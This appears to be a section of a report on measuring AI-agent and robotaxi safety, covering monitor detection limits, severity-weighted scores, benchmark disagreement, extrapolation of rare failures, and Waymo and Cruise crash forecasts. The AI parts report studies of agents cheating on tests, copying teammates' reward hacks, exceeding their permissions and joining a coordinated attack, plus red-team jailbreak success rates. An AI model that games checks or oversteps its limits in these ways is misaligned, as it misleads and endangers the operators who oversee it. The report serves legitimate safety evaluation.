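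Developers can get closer to real use by testing a new model on a sample of real tasks. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The mix of tasks is realistic, at least for OpenAI's own staff. But the ratio doesn't show how many incidents to expect, and a customer who gives the new model twice as much work would have about the same number of incidents as before.

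All these figures also depend on who or what detects the misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in tests where nobody had told the agents to cheat. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of cases, eight detected cases suggest ten real ones. False alarms inflate the count, and they matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves cheating and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. There will be about ten false alarms for every real case, so the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

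### How often and how badly

A count of violations treats a wrongly formatted refund and a deleted database alike. Rabanser and colleagues therefore combine frequency with severity:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

The severity weights described earlier range from 0.25 to 1. An agent that commits a medium-severity violation (weight 0.5) in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

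They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The safety analysis focused on simulated customer service for an airline. Newer models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over the same two years.

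That overall figure leaves out safety because rare catastrophes would disappear in the average. The paper's example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, the catastrophes would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a small gain in consistency would offset that loss. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead.

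The reasoning is sound, but it also applies to the safety score. Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the mean severity over all tasks, counting tasks without a violation as zero. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets 0.99, the same as the agent that causes a catastrophe in 1%. Over 100,000 tasks, the first would cause 4,000 minor violations and the second 1,000 catastrophes. The paper also reports frequency and average severity separately, and a buyer should look at these before the combined score because they show the difference between the two agents.

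The test is also too small to rule out rare severe violations. The customer-service benchmark has 26 usable tasks, and each agent attempted every task five times. An agent with no severe violations in those 130 runs could still have a true severe violation rate of about 2.3%, or higher if repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

### Four benchmarks without a common ranking

Averaging over several benchmarks may not give a fairer picture than relying on one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks. These tested whether agents obey harmful requests, follow instructions hidden in the material they read, or break constraints to reach a goal.

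*Kendall's W* measures agreement between rankings and is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average. The four benchmarks scored 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of a shared ranking. Gray Swan's results also vary by risk. Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that the Gemini models are among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions.

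Benchmarks can rank models differently without being wrong, since a model can refuse a criminal's request and still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email. An average rank therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks go into it. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers should give most weight to the results on hidden instructions. If the agent works only with the company's own code, the results on cheating are probably more useful.

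### More than half of the team

A single score for a team of agents can hide which agents broke the rules. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at each agent separately in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. A *harness* is the software that connects agents to their tools, controls what they can access and passes messages between them. The study covers 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering, with an average of 4.6 agents per task. Each agent had its own permissions, and hidden logs recorded its tool calls, file use and messages.

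Under every harness, more than half of the agents broke at least one rule in an average task. With one faulty agent in each team, the share would be only about a fifth, and an operator could solve the problem by replacing that agent. When most of the team breaks rules, the cause is more likely to be something the agents share, such as the model or the harness. The harness does seem to matter. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 for keeping within its permissions in the OpenClaw harness but 0.34 in Codex, where it took many more actions. (A score of 1 means no violations.)

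Agents that handled important data, coordinated the others or carried out the final step still broke rules more often than the rest. Teamwork itself also lowered scores, from 0.91 to 0.64 for proper use of tools and from 0.85 to 0.63 for proper access to data. An operator who tested agents only one at a time would have expected far fewer violations than the teams committed.

The share of agents with a violation can also mislead, because it rises with the length of the task. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of its actions, independently, and takes 35 actions, the chance of at least one violation is 51%. A report that more than half of the agents broke a rule can therefore describe a team in which 98% of actions follow the rules.

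Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose counting actions instead. For a team of M agents, where agent i takes Tᵢ actions and vᵢₜ is 1 if its action t breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, the unsafe-action rate is

U = (Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ Tᵢ)

This is the pooled average from the start of this report, with actions in place of hours. It avoids the problem with long tasks but no longer shows how the violations are spread. Suppose five agents take 35 actions each:

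| Violations by each agent | Share of all actions (U) | Share of agents with a violation | Highest rate for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.9% | 20% | 14.3% |
| 35, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The first two teams have the same U, although the first probably needs a better harness and the second a replacement for one agent.

Raza and colleagues also want a veto to stop good results elsewhere from hiding a safety problem. A system gets the lowest safety grade if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, however well it does otherwise. This is stricter than the overall score of Liu and colleagues, which multiplies a score for rule-keeping by a score for task performance. A system that scores 0.5 for rule-keeping and 0.8 for the task gets 0.4 overall, the same as one that scores 0.8 for rule-keeping and 0.5 for the task, so success at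 the task can still make up for violations.

The veto doesn't yet apply to teams, because the framework's first version proposes the formula for U but doesn't use it. If the same 20% threshold applied, the third team in the table would narrowly fail. Adding a sixth agent with 35 harmless actions would lower U to 16.7%, and the team would pass even though one of its agents breaks a rule every time it acts. The framework's default grades for such rates are also lenient, since anything below 5% counts as "excellent". The first two teams would earn that grade, although 1,000 such tasks would produce 5,000 violations. The framework requires logs that assign every violation to the right agent, so an evaluator could use them to calculate each agent's rate and apply the veto to the highest.

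### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Multiplying a rate measured in tests by the number of agents assumes that agents behave the same way in a group as they do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and had its work accepted, 94% cheated too.

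Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

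A simplified example shows how agents' influence on one another can change a forecast. Suppose 100 agents work one after another and can all see the earlier work. Each has a 2% chance of cheating if no earlier agent has cheated, and a 44% chance if one has. The chance of at least one case is 87%, the same as for independent agents that each have a 2% chance of cheating, but the expected number of cases is about 26 instead of two. Neither the fleet failure probability nor any test of a single agent shows this difference.

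Contact between agents raises each agent's own probability of failure, whereas the shared faults discussed earlier changed only the timing of failures and not their expected number. An operator therefore needs failure rates from tests in which agents communicate as they will at work. Such behaviour also occurs outside experiments. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating OpenAI agents had joined one attack, which would be practically impossible if each agent had a small, independent chance of taking part.

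### From a thousand queries to a million

Some harmful answers are so rare that no test of practical size will produce them, but a model that handles millions of queries may still give them. *Extreme-value methods* use the worst results in a small sample to estimate how bad the worst result in a much larger sample will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies this approach to language models.

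The calculation starts with the probability that a particular query produces the harmful answer. Developers can measure tiny probabilities without waiting for the answer to appear, because a language model calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 50%, the model gives exactly that answer about once in a million attempts. Raza and colleagues point out that some companies don't reveal these probabilities to customers, so an outside evaluator may need the developer's help.

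The next step is to see how the worst query changes as the sample grows. Write each probability as 10⁻ᴸ, so that a lower L means a more dangerous query. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has L = 9 and the worst in 1,000 has L = 6. L has fallen by a third while the number of queries grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst query in n has

L = 6 × (2/3)^(log₁₀(n / 1,000))

| Number of queries | L for the worst query | Probability of the harmful answer | Basis |
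|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion | test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million | test |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% | forecast |

In the test, the model seemed practically incapable of giving the harmful answer, but a million queries would probably include one that produces it about once in 60 attempts. On the same curve, asking a million different queries once each would produce roughly 0.1 harmful answers on average, several times as many as asking the worst query once.

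The forecast is sensitive to errors in the test. If the worst query in 1,000 had about a third of the probability in the example, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.4%. If it had about three times the probability, the forecast would rise to 5.6%. The single worst result in a small sample depends largely on chance, as it did for the warehouse robots, so fitting the curve to a larger group of the worst results is safer. Developers can also check the curve by fitting it to 1,000 queries and comparing the forecast with a test of 100,000. They need a new forecast for each new version of the model.

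The method is harder to use for agents than for single answers. An agent can delete the wrong file in many ways, and what it does next depends on what its tools return, so the evaluator can't calculate the risk from the probability of a single string of tokens and has to run each task repeatedly. With 1,000 runs per task, the evaluator can't distinguish probabilities far below 1 in 1,000 from zero.

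These forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers violate this assumption because they search for the worst query. In one set of results from Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through their safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded if every message had the same independent chance of success. Some of those who failed may have given up after a few messages, but the 2.8% rate is still a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent attacker can do.

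## Which figures have matched the harm that followed?

People use last year's safety figures to make decisions about next year, so it matters whether those figures predict later incidents. One way to test a figure is to multiply the old incident rate by the new exposure and compare the result with the number of incidents that happened. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple assumption, such as that robotaxis crash as often as human drivers. The same test can show whether figures from one city predict incidents in another.

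Waymo's pooled crash rate does fairly well on both versions. The favourable averages that its rival Cruise published in 2023 did not reveal the fault that later ended Cruise's driverless service. There is much less evidence about most of the other figures in use.

### Waymo's crash rate from one year to the next

Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. At that rate, the next 6.1 million miles would have brought about 12 more. Kusano and colleagues list 15 police-reported crashes in the first 7.1 million miles, which leaves 13 for the later period. The match is mostly luck, because two crashes in the first million miles are compatible with anywhere from one or two to 44 crashes in the next 6.1 million.

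The IIHS study provides a better test because the same three people judged every Waymo crash by the same rule. Teoh and colleagues counted 16 crashes in 9.1 million driverless miles in 2023. At that rate, Waymo would have had 70 crashes in its 40 million miles in 2024, but it had 47. At the human rate it would have had 161, so Waymo's 2023 rate was by far the better forecast, though about 50% too high. The lower rate in 2024 may not reflect a real improvement, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

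Teoh and colleagues compare their result with those of two earlier studies. The first put the crash rate of Google's self-driving cars 64% below that of human drivers, and the second put Waymo's 55% below. Teoh and colleagues put it 68% below, and conclude that the company is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

The three percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. The Google cars had a person behind the wheel. The 55% covers crashes reported to the police, while the 68% covers crashes that the researchers thought a reasonable person would have reported. Most of the driving behind the 55% is also part of the 68%. Method alone can move such figures by several points. For the same 7.1 million miles, the preprint by Kusano and colleagues gave reductions of 57% for police-reported crashes and 85% for injury crashes, while *Credibility-Weighted Pricing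 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites 55% and 80% from the published version.

### Why the reduction stays near 82%

Waymo's own releases look remarkably steady:

| Miles covered | Fewer crashes with serious injury or worse | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 million, to mid-2025 | 91% | 80% |
| 170 million, to December 2025 | 92% | 82% |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | 95% | 82% |

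The first row comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) and the others from Waymo. Each release includes all the miles in the earlier ones, which partly explains why the figures are steady. If we assume that the human benchmark stayed the same, we can roughly estimate the results for the new miles alone. Waymo had about 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the 70 million miles after mid-2025, and about 82% fewer in the next 100 million. This is the strongest evidence that Waymo's average predicts its later harm, because the new periods are long and contain dozens of injury crashes.

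The figures for serious injuries are less certain. They imply that all three of Waymo's confirmed serious crashes happened before 2026. At the earlier rate, the next 100 million miles would have brought 1.8 more on average, with about a 17% chance of none. Some cases may also still be waiting for a police report.

Over a longer period, the percentage has stayed nearly steady because Waymo's injury crash rate and the human benchmark have both risen. In the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 0.42 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 2.78. By June 2026 its rate was 0.67, about 60% higher, although the early figure is based on only three crashes. The benchmark had risen 36% to 3.77, partly because Waymo now adjusts it for the areas where its cars drive.

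Those areas do change. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* describes a robotaxi service that began in parts of San Francisco where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the service moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate for the places it drove was more than 30% above the county's. A service's raw crash rate could therefore rise during such a move even if its software improved.

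The same authors, who work for Waymo, warn that an all-time average becomes less sensitive to changes as miles accumulate. Suppose a bad software update doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate for the next 10 million miles, which the fleet now covers in under three weeks. The update would cause about seven extra injury crashes, but the all-time reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo combines all its software releases in this figure because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. That is reasonable for measuring Waymo's total effect so far, but it makes the figure poor at detecting a recent rise in crashes.

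### What happens in a city the fleet hasn't seen?

A city that expects robotaxis could forecast injury crashes in two ways. It could take Waymo's crash rate from other cities and multiply it by the expected mileage. Or it could take the local human rate and apply the percentage reduction that Waymo achieved elsewhere. Waymo's published figures through June 2026 let us try both, leaving out one city at a time and predicting it from the other four:

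| City | Actual injury crashes | Forecast from Waymo's rate elsewhere | Forecast from Waymo's percentage reduction elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 67 | 28 |
| San Francisco | 55 | 56 | 150 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 41 | 24 |
| Austin | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The plain crash rate predicted injury crashes much better than the percentage did. Waymo's rate varies between cities by a factor of 1.7, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4, so whatever makes a city dangerous for human drivers seems to affect Waymo much less. San Francisco's unusually high benchmark may explain part of the large error there, but the percentage also predicted less than half of the injury crashes in Los Angeles and only about half of those in Phoenix.

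The plain rate isn't perfect either, since the gap between 41 and 58 in Los Angeles is larger than chance would normally produce. The test covers only five cities, all in overlapping years and none with much snow. Atlanta is the closest the test has to a new place, and Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes there after 5.4 million miles, close to the 87% after 8.6 million.

Forecasts of all reported crashes, including minor ones, have been less accurate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 to predict the number of crashes in each of four cities from data on the other three. With a single pooled rate, it predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, which had 134, and about 38 in Austin, which had 74.

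Some of this error comes from how the paper estimates each city's mileage. It divides the fleet's miles in the period by each city's share of all miles driven up to December 2025, which undercounts miles in cities where the fleet grew late. It gives Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, although Waymo's totals imply that the cars drove about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone. If we spread each city's miles evenly within 2025 and within the first half of 2026, Austin gets about 13 million, and the forecasts become 62 crashes for Austin and about 220 for Phoenix. The Phoenix forecast is still far off, so the cities do seem to differ.

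Models that allow for such differences predicted the missing city much better than the single rate. The paper compared four such models, including one that learned which cities resemble each other, but could not show which was best. It estimates that identifying the best one would take about 12 cities.

Its forecasts for three new cities look too low. They are 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, but the lowest rate in the four existing cities is 2.9. The forecasts appear to leave out the effect that the model estimates for each software version. The most common version multiplies the crash rate by about six, which would raise the forecasts to roughly 4 to 7.

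### Cruise's claims before October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. It completed its first million driverless miles by February 2023, then reported 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in a comparable environment, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. It counted 36 collisions, one of which led to a reported injury. In September 2023, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) raised the two percentages to 65% and 74%.

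Days later, on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, as Insurance Journal (2023) reports. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software mistook the impact for a side collision, after which it would normally pull over out of traffic. The car therefore drove on and dragged her forward.

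California suspended Cruise's robotaxis, and on 26 October the company paused its driverless fleet across the country. A week later it filed a recall for the software, which had the same fault in all 950 units.

Cruise's average was open to doubt before the crash. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates within San Francisco, mostly from reports to state and federal regulators:

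| Driving in San Francisco | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| Automated cars with safety drivers | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 | 14 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Cruise, driverless | 0.7 | 44 | 60.5 | 2.8 |

By this count, Cruise crashed about four times as often as Uber drivers but had slightly fewer injury crashes per mile. Cruise could have advertised its injury crash rate as evidence of safety, even as a critic cited its overall crash rate to call for a suspension. But two injury crashes are too few to show whether Cruise was safer.

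The rate of 60.5 also has problems. Uber drivers may not report every scrape, whereas robotaxi companies had to report any contact. The mileage for Cruise also looks too low. It counts 0.73 million miles in passenger programmes up to August 2023, but Cruise had already driven a million miles by February. If the 44 crashes happened over 2 million miles, which Cruise expected to reach by the middle of the year, the rate would be 22 per million miles, still about 40% above the Uber rate.

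Cruise's human benchmark was much higher, at 65 crashes per million miles, or one per 15,414 miles. Some of the difference is legitimate, because the study used sensors and other records to find crashes that drivers might never report. But Chen and Shladover suspect that the study counted some crashes twice, and they criticise it for using a higher estimate for the whole city than for the small area where the researchers were more confident. The larger of the study's two groups of cars had 36 crashes per million miles. With that figure as the benchmark, Cruise's reduction would be about 37% instead of 65%.

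In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues judged that 38 of Cruise's driverless crashes in 2023 were, or may have been, worth reporting to the police. Most were in San Francisco. Human drivers would have 38 such crashes in 14 million miles at the IIHS rate for that area, or in 6.6 million miles at the higher rate that Kusano and colleagues use for the city itself. Cruise published too little mileage data for an exact comparison, but its cars were probably crashing more often than human drivers by this measure too.

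### A fault too rare for a million miles

Even a perfectly measured average would not have revealed the fault that caused the dragging. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so the chance of such a collision in the first million miles was between 1% and 10%.

The fault would also have added little risk compared with the risk from human drivers. It adds 0.01 to 0.1 dangerous collisions per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles. A fleet could have had this fault in every car and still injured far fewer people than human drivers do. But if 950 cars each drove 24,000 miles a year, the fault would cause a dangerous collision once every five months to four years.

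The Cruise case is therefore clear evidence that a good average doesn't rule out a serious fault in every car. It is weaker evidence against averages in general, because independent figures already suggested that Cruise's own average was too favourable. Averages also depend on complete reports, and NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the October crash.

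### One collision, then a recall

Cruise had found earlier faults in the same way. The only injury in its first million miles happened during an unprotected left turn. The police assigned responsibility to the other driver, but Cruise changed its software and issued a recall. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes another recall after a collision with a city bus in March 2023. In all three cases, engineers investigated a single crash and found behaviour that other cars could repeat. A fleet-wide rate would not have changed noticeably until many more such crashes had happened.

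NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. These four cases were enough to identify a type of situation that needed attention, though far too few to estimate a rate.

Waymo's school bus recall shows the same limit in a fleet with a much better record. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases since the start of the school year, none of which injured anyone. That month, eWeek reported 91% fewer serious crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes for Waymo.

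The recall is consistent with the averages, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child adds miles but no crash, which slightly lowers the crash rate. A count of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would have shown the risk. The averages still held up as forecasts, since Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was about the same over the following six months.

Even a collision with a child barely changes the total number of injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues mention that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened an investigation in 2026 after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. In Waymo's data through June 2026, one such crash would account for about half a percent of all injury crashes. It may still be better evidence of how the cars behave near schools than the rest of the total.

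### Disengagements and the person behind the wheel

Before robotaxis had enough crashes to count, many people judged them by *disengagements*, the moments when a safety driver takes over from the software. California requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements. They were meant to show how often the software met a situation it couldn't handle.

Chen and Shladover say that California never defined its reporting requirement precisely enough to get uniform and complete reports of the disengagements that matter for safety. A company also no longer has to report disengagements to the state's motor vehicle department once it has a permit for commercial service, which is when the reports would be most useful.

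Even with a strict definition, the count would depend on both how well the software drives and how cautious the safety driver is. Suppose two companies' software is equally good and would crash ten times in a million miles without safety drivers. One company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 1,000 times over that distance. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 50 times. The first company looks 20 times worse, although its cars probably crash less often during testing.

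Some disengagements prevent crashes. Chen and Shladover cite a study in which 68% of disengagements happened in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. In their own data, the driver had taken over just before impact in 26 of the 145 crashes during supervised driving. A useful count would separate urgent cases from routine ones, for example by replaying each situation in simulation without the driver's intervention.

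Crash rates with a safety driver on board aren't a reliable substitute either. The supervised cars in the table above, from four companies including Waymo and Cruise, had 15.7 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 16 crashes in its later driverless miles and Cruise about 11. Waymo had 14 and Cruise had 44. Cruise's mileage may be too low, but the example shows that a regulator who applies one rate to several companies can miss differences between them.

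### Can minor crashes and near misses stand in for injuries?

Minor incidents are an attractive measure of safety because they are common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with safety drivers were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions, but serious collisions were much rarer. Waymo therefore used the low-severity rates to track its progress over time. Those rates can show progress on serious collisions only if whatever reduces low-severity collisions also reduces serious ones.

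The four cities in the insurance paper give little support for that assumption. With the corrected mileage, San Francisco had about 6.2 reported crashes per million miles, Austin 5.8, Los Angeles 4.8 and Phoenix 3.4. But Waymo's rate of injury crashes was highest in Los Angeles and lowest in Austin. Light bumps don't explain why Austin had so many reported crashes and so few injuries, because it had the smallest share of impacts that changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Four cities are too few to rule out a link, but a planner who used all reported crashes to decide where injuries were most likely would have chosen San Francisco instead of Los Angeles.

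Minor and severe harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose robots take over the heavy lifting in a warehouse and also speed up the work. Severe injuries fall from 20 to 12 a year, while minor ones, such as strains from repeated movements, rise from 40 to 70. Total injuries rise by 37% even though severe injuries fall by 40%. Judging the robots by total injuries would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging them by severe injuries alone, so minor and severe injuries need separate figures.

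Near misses raise a similar problem. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for braking hard without good reason, which can cause the driver behind to hit them. According to Smart Cities Dive, the investigators analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and concluded that a software problem had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise (2024) disagreed and counted eight crashes that might be related.

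That is roughly one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. NHTSA found that the danger depended largely on where the car was and how visible it was to others, so a software update that halves the events may not halve the crashes. If the update mainly removed harmless braking on empty streets, the number of crashes would hardly change. NHTSA found a real fault, but it didn't test whether the number of braking events in one period predicts crashes in the next.

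Extreme-value methods, which the last section applied to language models, can also forecast crashes from near misses. Suppose cameras record 1,000 occasions in a month when two vehicles came within one second of colliding. On 400 of these they came within 0.8 seconds, and on 160 within 0.6 seconds. The number falls by 60% for each 0.2 seconds closer to a collision. If that pattern continues down to zero, where the vehicles touch, the forecast is about ten crashes a month.

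As with language models, small errors in the pattern change the forecast a lot. If the number falls by 50% at each step, the forecast is 31 crashes, but if it falls by 70%, the forecast is only two or three. Real models fit a more flexible curve, but they still extend it beyond the data. They also rely on the assumption that a crash is just a closer near miss. This seems plausible for cars that cross paths at a junction, but it fails for the Cruise dragging, where the dangerous behaviour began only after the first impact.

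### Figures from simulation and from tests of AI agents

The multi-agent learning experiments described earlier mostly compare methods within the same simulation. A method that halves collisions there may do the same in a warehouse, but the simulated figure alone isn't evidence that it will. The 32 trials with six real drones were too few to test whether simulated collision rates hold for real robots.

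Rankings of AI agents are even newer. Gray Swan launched its tracker only this month, so nobody can yet know whether the models that cheat most in its 25 scenarios will also cause the most harm in use. A customer with enough runs could find out by recording the tracker's figures now, logging confirmed violations per thousand runs for each model over the next few months, and comparing the two rankings. The models would need similar work, because a model given riskier tasks would look worse than it is.
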